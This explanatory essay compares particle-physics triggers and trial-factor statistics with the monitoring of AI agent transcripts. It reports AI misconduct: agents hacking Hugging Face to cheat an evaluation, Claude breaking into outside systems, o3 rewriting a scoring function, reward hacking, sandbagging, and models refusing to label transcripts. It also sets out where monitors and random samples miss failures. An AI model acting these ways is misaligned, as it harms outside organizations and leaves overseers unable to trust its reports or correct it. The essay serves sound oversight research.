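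Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare models by which tools they choose, which is closer to how agents work. They give a model several equivalent tools for one job, such as three that create calendar entries, and record which one it calls. They repeat this 50 times in each of 20 situations. They then measure the distance between two models' choices and get a p-value by shuffling the model labels only within each situation. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself.

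They then kept the models the same and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider can add to every request. The text-based test from Gao and colleagues wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and the tool-choice test did so in one. For three of the five models, a system prompt consisting of a single space was enough to cause this error in the text-based test. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but the wide gap suggests that a team comparing agents should compare the agents' actions first.

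Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to detect a change that affects only some responses. They sent some requests to a substitute model and the rest to the genuine one. With one pair of models, the test missed a substitute that answered half of the requests, and with another it missed one that answered 60% (λ = 0.5 and 0.6 in the mixture formula). A failure in 1% of sessions would have to be far more distinctive than a preference for one calendar tool for such a test to find it.

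*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding failures that nobody has described. The researchers give two versions of a model the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference between the versions in plain language. Another language model then uses that description to judge which version wrote each new response. The researchers keep only descriptions that pass a statistical test, corrected for the number of descriptions they tried.

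To check the method, the researchers secretly gave one version of a model a persona. The method identified it in all four runs for each of 36 personas. They also applied the method to a model in which they had edited ten facts. The edited model often drifted into unrelated material about Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. The researchers had not set up the method to look for any of these side effects.

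Those changes were common, but the method would have difficulty detecting a rare failure. If a failure affects 1% of responses, a set of 20 has only an 18% chance of containing an example. A perfect description of the failure would also do little to distinguish the versions. With failure rates of 1% and 0.1%, its AUROC would be 0.5045, while the weakest descriptions that passed the researchers' test generally scored between 0.57 and 0.62. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss rare failures, and they leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

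A weakly supervised classifier might help with rare failures by choosing which transcripts the language model reads. In the worked example, the failure appears in only 1% of A's sessions but in about a third of those with a skipped test. If the classifier learned to rank sessions with skipped tests highly, the top 20 transcripts would contain six or seven with the failure, which might be enough for a language model or a person to describe it.

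## Which events or transcripts should get a closer look?

The LHC's trigger discards more than 99.99% of events before physicists train a classifier on the data, so later searches can only find signals in the events that remain. AI companies can store most of their transcripts, but nobody can read all of them closely, so the companies also have to choose which ones to examine.

### Two stages and no second chance

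Bunches of protons cross inside CMS once every 25 nanoseconds. The first stage of the trigger, called Level-1, runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular calculation. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the time limit for a Level-1 decision as 3.8 microseconds. New data keep arriving during that time, so the detector must hold data from about 150 crossings in temporary memory. After each decision, the electronics either pass the event on or overwrite it.

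The second stage is software on a large bank of computers. It has far more time per event, enough to reconstruct the tracks of individual particles.

| Stage | Time for each event | Events in, per second | Events out, per second | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (Level-1) | 3.8 microseconds | 40 million | 100,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Software | A fraction of a second | 100,000 | About 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

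Most Level-1 triggers apply simple rules to rough measurements. One common rule adds up the jets' momentum perpendicular to the beam and keeps the event if the total is high enough. A rule like this can accept many kinds of signal, but low-energy jets are so common that physicists have to set a high threshold to limit the number of events kept. If a new particle produces only low-energy debris, the trigger will discard most of its events.

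Physicists set a trigger threshold by capacity, accepting as many events as the next stage can handle. It has a different purpose from the 5 sigma threshold for a discovery. A trigger can be useful even if nearly every event it keeps is worthless, because each one takes up only a little storage, whereas a valuable event it rejects is lost for good.

### Random events, fixed fractions and short records

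Any rule for selecting events distorts the picture of the background. If physicists trained an outlier detector on events that had passed a high momentum threshold, it would treat high-energy collisions as normal. They therefore keep a zero-bias sample of events chosen at random, regardless of content.

Suppose an experiment produces 40 million events a second and keeps 100 of them at random, or 8.64 million a day. Physicists can use this sample to predict how a new trigger would behave before they switch it on. If 216 of the 8.64 million events pass the trigger, it would accept about 1,000 events a second. But the sample would be nearly useless for finding a new particle. If the particle appears in one event in a billion, a day's sample has less than a 1% chance of containing one.

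Prescaling keeps a fixed fraction of the events that pass a rule. Suppose 50,000 events a second pass a low momentum threshold, which is too many to keep, so the trigger stores one in every 1,000. After 100 seconds it has 5,000 events, and multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 5 million events, accurate to about 1.4%. That is good enough for measuring a common process, but a rare one can be lost. By the gain formula from the bump hunt, ε_s/√ε_b, keeping 0.1% of both signal and background multiplies the significance by 0.001/√0.001, or about 0.03, so an excess that would have been 5 sigma in the full data shrinks to less than 0.2 sigma.

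Scouting keeps more events but records less about each. The experiment stores the rough particle energies and directions that the trigger has already calculated, and drops the raw detector data. If a full record takes 1 megabyte and a short one takes 10 kilobytes, the same storage holds 100 times as many short records. With 100 times as much signal and background, the significance of an excess rises tenfold, as long as the short records contain the measurements that reveal it. Physicists can't later check details they didn't store. Vami reports that CMS is now using scouting data for a weakly supervised search in events with two muons.

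CMS also "parks" some data, which means it stores complete events and delays full processing until computers are free. A company that stores transcripts and reads them later does much the same thing.

### Two triggers without a signal model

CMS runs two anomaly triggers in Level-1, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to try to keep unusual events that no ordinary rule would accept. Both were trained on zero-bias data to model what is normal.

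According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), AXOL1TL takes up to 19 objects that the trigger has already put together, such as possible muons, jets and sums of energy, and needs about 50 nanoseconds to process them. It is a variational autoencoder, but in 2024 only the encoder, the half that compresses each event into a short code, ran in the trigger. Leaving out the decoder saves time and space on the chip. The encoder is enough because training pushes the codes of ordinary events toward zero, so the squared distance of a code from zero can serve as an anomaly score. An event with the code (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) would get a score of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14, while one with the code (2, −1.5, 3) would get 15.25.

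CMS changed AXOL1TL in 2025. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) describes a fifth version, which scores events by reconstruction error and so needs the decoder as well as the encoder. An extra network first turns the objects into more useful features. The whole system still fits within the Level-1 time limit.

CICADA runs earlier, before the trigger has assembled any objects. Its input is an image of 18 × 14 pixels that shows how much energy each part of the calorimeter, the detector's energy-measuring layer, absorbed. It can therefore use information that is no longer available to AXOL1TL. A full autoencoder for these images would be too large for the chip, so CMS used a technique called knowledge distillation:

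1. Train a large autoencoder, the "teacher", on zero-bias images.
2. Run it on many images and record the reconstruction error for each.
3. Train a much smaller network, the "student", to predict that error directly from the image.
4. Put only the student in the trigger.

The student takes about 100 nanoseconds and only has to produce one number, while the teacher rebuilds 252 pixels. But the student may imitate the teacher badly on images unlike those it was trained on, and an anomaly trigger most needs to score those unfamiliar images correctly.

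During 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion events for permanent storage, some of which ordinary triggers also accepted and would have kept anyway. The events that only these two selected made up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate, or fewer than 1,000 of the 100,000 events passed on each second.

The value of these events is harder to judge. Vami shows that familiar particles, including the Z boson, stand out clearly among the two-muon events that AXOL1TL selected. The Z boson, which is rarer and more energetic than the others, is enhanced the most. So AXOL1TL does favor rare processes, but ordinary triggers also favor energetic events and easily catch the Z boson. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) provides more relevant evidence. It describes AXOL1TL's selection as "orthogonal" to that of traditional triggers, meaning it tends to pick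 different events. Physicists still have to search those events to learn whether any contain something new.

### From cheap checks to expensive ones

An agent's next step usually takes seconds, so a monitor has millions of times longer than a Level-1 trigger to decide. Its main constraint is the cost of careful reading. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them and the other evidence. That is about $300 per transcript. At that price, a company with 10,000 sessions a week would pay $3 million a week. Ordinary monitoring would cost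 far less, because routine sessions are much shorter and METR was reconstructing a complicated attack. But few companies could afford to investigate every session that thoroughly.

Like physicists, AI companies run simple checks on everything and more intensive checks on whatever the simple ones select. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents in layers. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. The aim is to let people intervene before an incident gets worse.

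A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This takes very little extra compute, because the model calculates its activations anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time.

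Such a probe is more like an ordinary trigger than like AXOL1TL. It has a signal model, because someone has to decide that reward hacking is worth detecting and collect examples of it. The probe might also respond to an unfamiliar kind of failure if that failure produces similar activity inside the model, but this is not guaranteed.

The first layer matters most for undescribed failures because later layers normally receive only what it passes on. Suppose a company has a million sessions, of which 100 contain a failure. The probes flag 20,000 sessions, including 80 of the failures. A model then reviews the flagged sessions and recognizes 90% of the 80 failures, or 72. A better reviewer could recover the eight it missed, but not the 20 that the probes missed, because it never receives those sessions. A team that wants to catch unfamiliar failures therefore needs another way to send sessions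 to the later layers, such as an outlier score or random selection.

Companies could also set thresholds as physicists do, by deciding how many sessions they can review and taking those with the highest scores. This keeps the workload steady. In the earlier test of a trip-planning agent, a fixed threshold would have swamped reviewers, because a harmless new tool made most normal runs set off an alarm. Companies should still count how many sessions exceed a fixed threshold, because a sudden jump shows that either the agent or its work has changed.

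### Searching 481 million transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic did an unusually large search of stored transcripts. In some cybersecurity evaluations, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how Anthropic looked for cases in which models had then broken into other organizations' systems.

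The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30. To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

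Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, records of training tasks, and logs from agents working under other agents. The scan had two stages:

1. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
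2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The scan found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This first pass was a little like scouting, because it examined a very large number of records in very limited detail. It kept about one transcript in 52, compared with one event in 400 for Level-1. But it was also a conventional search for a described failure, so it would not have flagged an agent that misreported its work without leaving any trace of internet access, however serious the deception.

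The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is modest evidence that it works. A scan with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time, so this result rules out catch rates below about 47% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 60%. The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent, but all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner and had the same basic cause. The scan may be worse at finding incidents that look different.

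The earlier omission was a failure of coverage. Even a perfect monitor would have missed the fourth incident, because nobody gave it the right transcripts. Physicists have less trouble with this, since every crossing passes through Level-1 and they know how many crossings there were. A company's transcripts may be spread across teams, storage systems and outside partners, with no complete list. A simple check is to compare the number of transcripts in a scan with an independent count of sessions, such as billing records or server logs. A large gap would show, before anyone starts reading, that some transcripts are missing.

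### What a random sample can rule out

For AI agents, the equivalent of a zero-bias sample is a random sample of the transcripts that no monitor flagged. Reviewers read every transcript in the sample closely. If they find no failures, they can put an upper limit on how common failures are in the other unflagged transcripts.

Suppose a fraction r of the unflagged transcripts contain a failure. The chance that n random transcripts contain none is

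(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so finding nothing rules out any rate above

r ≈ 3/n

at 95% confidence. If reviewers read 50,000 unflagged transcripts and find no failure, the rate is at most about 3/50,000, or 60 in a million. Up to 60 failures could therefore remain in a million unflagged transcripts. The calculation makes no assumption about what a failure looks like, but it does assume that reviewers miss nothing.

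If they recognize only a fraction s of the failures in front of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn).

| Share of failures that reviewers recognize | Most failures that could remain in a million transcripts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 |
| 80% | 75 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 10% | 600 |

Hall and Thompson tested AI models as reviewers on agent transcripts that people had labeled for misbehavior. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). They would also raise about 2,500 false alarms in 50,000 normal transcripts, and someone would have to check these before reporting that the sample contained no failures. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are much better suited to estimating how common misbehavior is than to catching every case.

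Those results are for kinds of misbehavior that the reviewers had been told to look for. The share they would recognize of failures nobody had described to them is unknown and could be much lower. METR warned that its main AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Such a reviewer could accept the agent's own explanation of a failure. Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all. If a reviewer refuses only the most alarming transcripts, the remaining sample is no longer random, and the limit doesn't apply.

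For some failures, such as the skipped software tests, close reading doesn't help. Reviewers could read 50,000 sessions without recognizing a single case of the new failure, so the limit would be meaningless.

Random samples also tend to miss very rare failures. Anthropic's first pass left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If reviewers had read 50,000 of those at random and found nothing, up to 28,000 failures could have remained. To be confident that fewer than ten remained, they would have needed to read more than 100 million. Targeted searches are the only practical way to look for something that rare. But a failure in 1% of sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 300.

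### Estimating what a monitor misses

A random sample is still useful when it does turn up failures, because it helps measure how much the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor's alarms lead to 100 confirmed failures, and a million transcripts go unflagged. Reviewers read 50,000 of the unflagged transcripts and find two more failures. That suggests about 40 missed failures in all, so the monitor caught about 100 out of 140, or 71%. Because the reviewers found only two, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 145, which puts the catch rate between roughly 41% and 95%. This estimate is rough, but better than one based on the monitor's own alarms, which contain no information about misses.

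OpenAI says it evaluates its monitors partly by auditing its current internal traffic. An audit can support this kind of estimate only if the auditors pick at least some of the transcripts at random and record how they picked them.

Teams can sample more efficiently by reading a different fraction of each kind of session, an idea borrowed from prescaling. In the invented example below, a company has 100,000 sessions and reviewers read just under 2,000.

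| Kind of session | Sessions | Fraction read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest anomaly scores | 500 | All | 3 | 3 |
| Access to live systems | 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All others | 94,500 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 |

Reviewers found only six failures, but the estimated total is 123. Most of that estimate comes from a single transcript, so it is very uncertain. Still, the company would have concluded from its raw count alone that failures were concentrated among the highest scores, when most of them may be in ordinary sessions that reviewers rarely read.

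### Time to intervene

When someone describes a new kind of failure, a company that keeps its transcripts can search for it in old sessions that earlier monitors didn't flag. Physicists can't do the same with collisions that their trigger rejected, because the data from those collisions weren't saved.

Some information about agents is also lost permanently. A company may delete transcripts after a month to protect customers' privacy, or store only tool calls to save money. Storing only tool calls is a form of scouting, and it leaves no record of what the agents told their users.

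Rereading transcripts also can't undo an action. Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the January incident went undiscovered until August. Anthropic could still find it because the transcripts existed, but Claude had accessed the outside systems about seven months earlier. To prevent such harm, a monitor has to examine an action before the agent carries it out.

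Reviewing an agent's steps before they run also imposes a time limit, though a milder one than a collider's. Suppose an agent takes a step every five seconds and a careful review takes ten. If every step waits for a review, the work takes three times as long. If a fast probe sends only 2% of steps for review, the average delay is 0.2 seconds per step, and the work takes only 4% longer. Live monitoring therefore needs a quick first stage for much the same reason a collider does. Any harmful step that this stage passes will go ahead, but a slower review of the stored transcript can still reveal it, perhaps in time to stop the agent from repeating it.

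## When is the strangest result among thousands only chance?

A monitor that scores millions of transcripts will always have a highest score, and a physicist who scans a range of masses will always find a tallest bump. To judge whether such a result means anything, an analyst has to know how extreme the top result would typically be if the data contained only background. That depends on how many places the analyst looked.

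### The price of looking in many places

A 3 sigma excess has a p-value of 0.00135 in any one place. If an analyst checks 100 independent places that contain only background, the chance that at least one of them shows such an excess is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The more places an analyst searches, the more likely a large excess is to appear somewhere by chance. This is the look-elsewhere effect. The local p-value, 0.00135, is the chance of an excess at least this large in the place where the analyst found it. The global p-value is the chance of one at least this large anywhere in the search, which is 0.13 for 100 independent places and 0.74 for 1,000. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, or about 94 for 100 places.

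The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests:

p_global ≤ N × p_local

For 100 places this gives 0.135, very close to the exact answer. The analyst would need a local excess of about 4.2 sigma to reach a global p-value of 0.00135. In the CMS search described earlier, six selections at 40 or more masses make at least 240 tests. The largest excess, 2.9 sigma, has a local p-value of 0.0019. Multiplying that by 240 gives about 0.45.

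Bonferroni's limit is valid even when the tests are related, but it can then be far too strict. If two mass windows share 90% of their events, their counts will nearly always rise and fall together, so testing the second window adds very little to the chance of a false alarm.

### Counting peaks in a continuous scan

Mass is continuous, so the number of tests is partly arbitrary. An analyst could test 100 masses or 10,000 in the same data. Bonferroni's correction would be 100 times larger with 10,000, although the finer steps add almost no new chances for a fluctuation. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) replaces the number of tests with a count of peaks.

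At each mass m, the analyst calculates a test statistic q(m), which in large samples is the square of the local significance, so a 5 sigma excess has q = 25. In background-only data, q(m) wanders up and down as m changes. Each time it rises through a chosen level, it makes an "upcrossing". If the highest peak reaches c, then

p_global ≈ p_local + ⟨N(c₀)⟩ e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

where c₀ is a low reference level and ⟨N(c₀)⟩ is the average number of upcrossings of that level in background-only data. Peaks above 25 are so rare that physicists would need about 10 million simulated experiments to measure their frequency directly. Peaks above 0.5 occur several times in almost every experiment, so 100 simulations are enough to count them. The exponential then gives the rate at which peaks become rarer at higher levels.

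Gross and Vitells tried this on an invented search for a bump on a smooth background. With c₀ = 0.5, they counted an average of 4.34 upcrossings. Applying the formula to a 5 sigma peak gives:

- The upcrossing term is 4.34 × e^(−12.25) = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.
- The local p-value is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, because their test counts deficits as well as excesses.
- The sum is about 37 times the local p-value.

Counting only excesses halves both terms, so the trial factor stays at 37. A local excess of 5 sigma then has a global p-value of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 4.25 sigma. The formula was very accurate for large excesses when the researchers compared it with about a million simulated experiments.

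They also derived an approximation for the trial factor:

trial factor ≈ 1 + 𝒩 √(π/2) Z

Here Z is the local significance and 𝒩 is the effective number of independent regions, 5.58 in their example. The trial factor is larger than 𝒩 because the analyst also slides the bump to the best-fitting mass within each region. This effect is larger for higher peaks, so the trial factor rises from about 22 at 3 sigma to 36 at 5 sigma.

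The correction also depends on what the analyst is looking for. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, point out that a narrow bump can appear in more separate places than a wide one. Analysts who scan the same data for bumps of different widths therefore need different trial factors. Similarly, a monitoring team that divides behavior into 500 narrow categories has more chances to find a spurious rise than a team that uses ten broad ones.

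### Why physicists ask for 5 sigma

The 5 sigma convention dates from a time when nobody could calculate a trial factor for a single search. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, mostly in histograms that people inspected by eye. Chance alone would make more than 100 of these reach 3 sigma each year and about three reach 4 sigma, but a 5 sigma fluctuation would appear only about once in 35 years. He advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma.

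People were also bad at judging whether a bump in a histogram was significant. Grosso and colleagues describe a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real histogram among 100 that a computer had generated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the computer's histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

Physicists can now calculate the trial factor for a single search, but they still usually apply the 5 sigma threshold to the local significance. The same local significance can be stronger evidence in one search than in another. For the Higgs boson, ATLAS reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma, which fell to 5.1 sigma after correction for searching masses from 110 to 600 GeV. In a search with a trial factor of several hundred, a local 5 sigma excess may have a global significance below 4 sigma.

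Grosso and colleagues argue that one threshold also doesn't suit every kind of claim. A process that the Standard Model already predicts is much more plausible in advance than a new particle at an arbitrary mass, so it should need less evidence. They propose three thresholds, all for global significance:

- 5 sigma to claim a new particle.
- 3.5 sigma to confirm a process that the Standard Model predicts.
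- 3 sigma for a model-agnostic search to flag an anomaly, which physicists would then test on fresh data.

Analysts still have to decide how much to count as "elsewhere". A student might count only the masses in one search, while the head of a laboratory might count every search the laboratory runs. The same 3 sigma excess could therefore interest the student but mean nothing to the head. Physicists normally correct for a single analysis and rely on the high threshold to account for other searches. Grosso and colleagues ask analysts to state exactly which places they counted.

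### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more pairs of high-energy photons than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV. No known particle has that mass. In their later published results, the excesses looked much weaker after they corrected for the whole search.

| Experiment | Local significance | Global significance | Implied trial factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma | About 370 |
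| CMS | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma | About 160 |

The ATLAS trial factor was large partly because the analysts scanned over the bump's width as well as its mass. A global significance of 2.1 sigma means that in about one of every 56 such searches, background alone would produce an excess this strong somewhere in the scan.

Theorists had some reason to be interested, because two separate experiments had found an excess at nearly the same mass. Once ATLAS had reported an excess at 750 GeV, one there in CMS data needed much less correction for the number of masses searched. Physicists wrote about 500 papers on what the particle might be. In August 2016, both experiments reported that the bump did not appear in a larger set of new data, and most physicists concluded that it had been a fluctuation. The two collaborations had never claimed a discovery, and the global significances they published fairly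 reflected how weak the evidence was.

### When a classifier does the looking

In a bump hunt, the analyst knows which masses the search covered. A weakly supervised classifier, however, looks for any combination of features that is more common in one sample than in the other, so it makes a huge number of comparisons that nobody lists. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (Hein, Nachman and Shih, 2025) measures how these comparisons distort p-values.

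They began with a simple case, dividing background-only data into 25 cells and picking the cell with the largest excess. The p-value calculated from the same data was much too small. With 25 independent cells, the smallest p-value falls below 0.01 about 22% of the time. Neural networks and decision trees had the same problem. It was worse on simulated collisions with more features, and some p-values were so small that the computer returned zero.

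Training on half the data and testing on the other half gave correct p-values, but the classifier had less data to learn from and was less sensitive to a real signal. Dividing the data into five folds, as the LHC searches do, was a good compromise. It still left some p-values slightly too small, because the folds are not completely separate tests. If a chance excess is large enough to show up in every fold, the classifiers trained on the different folds will all select it, and the total across folds will include the whole excess.

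Stopping training early also reduced the distortion for neural networks, because they had less time to memorize fluctuations. But it made them worse at finding the signal, which they often learned only late in training.

The most reliable remedy, as with NPLM, is to run the whole procedure, including the training, on many simulated experiments with no signal. Grosso and colleagues call this the gold standard, because it accounts for everything the classifier does and lets analysts use all their data. The shortcut of counting upcrossings generally doesn't work for these classifiers, so confirming a 5 sigma result would take about 10 million rounds of training, or 19 years of computing at one minute per round.

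A team comparing two AI models could calibrate a classifier in a similar way. It could split the old model's transcripts into two random halves, train the classifier to tell them apart, and repeat this many times. Any difference the classifier found between the halves would be due to chance.

### Turning a score into a p-value

A raw anomaly score of 17.5, say, does not reveal how often normal data would score as high. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, convert scores to p-values by comparing each one with the scores of n background items that played no part in training:

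p = (1 + number of background items that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose a team has 9,999 normal transcripts, and four of them score at least as high as a new one. Counting the new one, five of 10,000 transcripts score that high, so its p-value is 5/10,000 = 0.0005. This method works for any kind of score, but with n normal transcripts the smallest p-value it can give is 1/(n + 1), which here is 1 in 10,000.

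The comparison items and the new item must also come from the same background. In a test on simulated collisions, Araz and Spannowsky's classifier gave higher scores to background events in the signal region than to those in the sidebands. Ordinary events in the signal region therefore looked surprising when compared with the sidebands, which produced a false excess of about 46 sigma. They removed it by weighting the sideband events to match those in the signal region.

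A look-elsewhere correction could not have fixed this error. Even a trial factor of a billion would reduce 46 sigma only to about 45.5. The correction accounts for chance fluctuations across many looks, which doesn't help if the analyst's background estimate is wrong.

### Tens of thousands of false alarms

When a monitor judges transcripts one at a time, each transcript is another chance for a false alarm. Anthropic's scan for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, that would produce about 48,000 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to check, one person working full time would need about four years.

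Requiring 5 sigma for each transcript would still leave about 138 false alarms. To expect fewer than one, the company would need a threshold of about 5.9 sigma, or a false positive rate of 1 in 481 million. The company would also find it very hard to show that a monitor had achieved this rate. By the 3/n rule used earlier for random samples, it would have to run the monitor on about 1.4 billion normal transcripts without a false alarm.

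Hall and Thompson found a similar trade-off when they tested five AI models as auditors of labeled transcripts. Trying harder to catch every real problem meant sifting through more false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an account of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that there would be 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Some cases were easy. All the auditors noticed when OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the scoring function so that every submission passed.

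As with TraceAegis, this ratio depends heavily on how common the failures are. With a catch rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%, we would expect 3,000 false alarms per 2,000 catches if about 3.3% of sessions contained reward hacking. If only 0.1% did, the same auditor would raise about 51 false alarms per catch.

When misbehavior is common, almost every accusation can be correct. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 97 tasks, the model GPT-Sol reached its answers without doing the work in about half of its runs. The researchers checked all 49 accusations against GPT-Sol by hand, along with 14 against Claude Sonnet, and found every one correct.

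### A shortlist with a limited share of errors

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false claim. That is appropriate for announcing a new particle, but too strict for a team that only wants a list of changes to investigate. That team could instead control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of items on its list that are false alarms.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

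1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate, α.
3. Compare the p-value in position k with (k/N) × α.
4. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below this limit, and keep everything up to there.

Suppose a team tracks 20 behaviors after a model update and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The five smallest p-values are below.

| Position | p-value | Limit | Kept? |
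|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |

The third behavior misses its limit, but the team keeps it because the fourth meets its own. With Bonferroni's correction at 10%, the team would keep only the first two, because the limit would be 0.005 for all 20 behaviors.

Grosso and colleagues compared Bonferroni's correction with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on 3,000 simulated searches, each with 50 categories of event, 10 of which contained a signal. On average, Bonferroni's correction found 3.4 of the 10 and Benjamini–Hochberg found 4.9. About 4% of the categories Benjamini–Hochberg selected contained no signal. It selected at least one such category in 22% of the searches, which would be unacceptable for announcing discoveries but is fine for deciding what to investigate.

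The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to rise together. For other kinds of dependence, the team can divide α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 20 behaviors this sum is about 3.6, so the limits become about 3.6 times stricter.

This method suits a list of behaviors better than a huge collection of single transcripts. If a company compared each of 481 million transcripts with a million normal ones, no p-value could be smaller than about one in a million. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 4,810 transcripts scored higher than every normal one, so ten disastrous sessions could have the ten highest scores and still not be flagged.

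### Watching continuously

Companies monitor agents continuously, and each new look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. If a team runs a separate test every week with a 5% false positive rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The risk is smaller when analysts retest one growing dataset, because successive results are similar. Grosso and colleagues judge the effect small for physicists, who require 5 sigma and analyze their data only in a few large batches. A team that uses a lower threshold and checks a live dashboard has more reason to worry about it.

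A test based on e-values avoids the problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is only background. The betting test described earlier for changes in model behavior multiplies its stake by a new e-value after each observation. If the analyst raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1,000, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000.

Suppose that agents normally skip a software test in 2% of sessions, and a team wants to know if the rate has risen to 2.7%. After each session, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the normal rate:

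- If the agent skipped the test, the factor is 0.027/0.020 = 1.35.
- If it didn't, the factor is 0.973/0.980 = 0.993.

At the normal rate, these factors average exactly 1. If the true rate is 2.7%, the stake typically reaches 1,000 after about 6,100 sessions, or a little over four days at 10,000 sessions a week.

The team can watch many behaviors by averaging their stakes, and the guarantee holds even if the behaviors are related. With 100 behaviors, a single stake must reach 100,000 to raise the average to 1,000. That takes about 10,200 sessions in this example, so watching 100 behaviors instead of one delays the alarm by only about three days.

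However, the team had to specify a rate of 2.7% in advance. Grosso and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to build powerful e-values for a signal that nobody has described. Harmless drift is also a problem. If the normal rate had risen to 2.5%, the stake would typically reach 1,000 in nine or ten days.

### Looks that nobody counted

All these corrections require the analyst to know how many tests there were. Suppose a team tries every combination of 10 prompts for its monitor, 5 alarm thresholds and 20 behaviors, then reports the most striking of the 1,000 results. If the results were independent, there would be a 74% chance of at least one 3 sigma excess from luck alone. The chance is lower if many combinations give similar results, but a reader who sees only one result can't tell how much lower.

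Physicists have the same difficulty. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar with Mass around 151 GeV"* (2021) recalculates the trial factor for a claimed new particle as about 12, where the original claim used 5. The critics said they couldn't correct for the claimants' choices of datasets and tests, because they didn't know what the claimants would have done if the data had been different.

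If the team kept a record of everything it tried, it can use a permutation test, rerunning all 1,000 combinations after each shuffle and keeping only the strongest result. This automatically accounts for similarities between combinations. Without a record, the team has to choose one combination and test it on fresh data.

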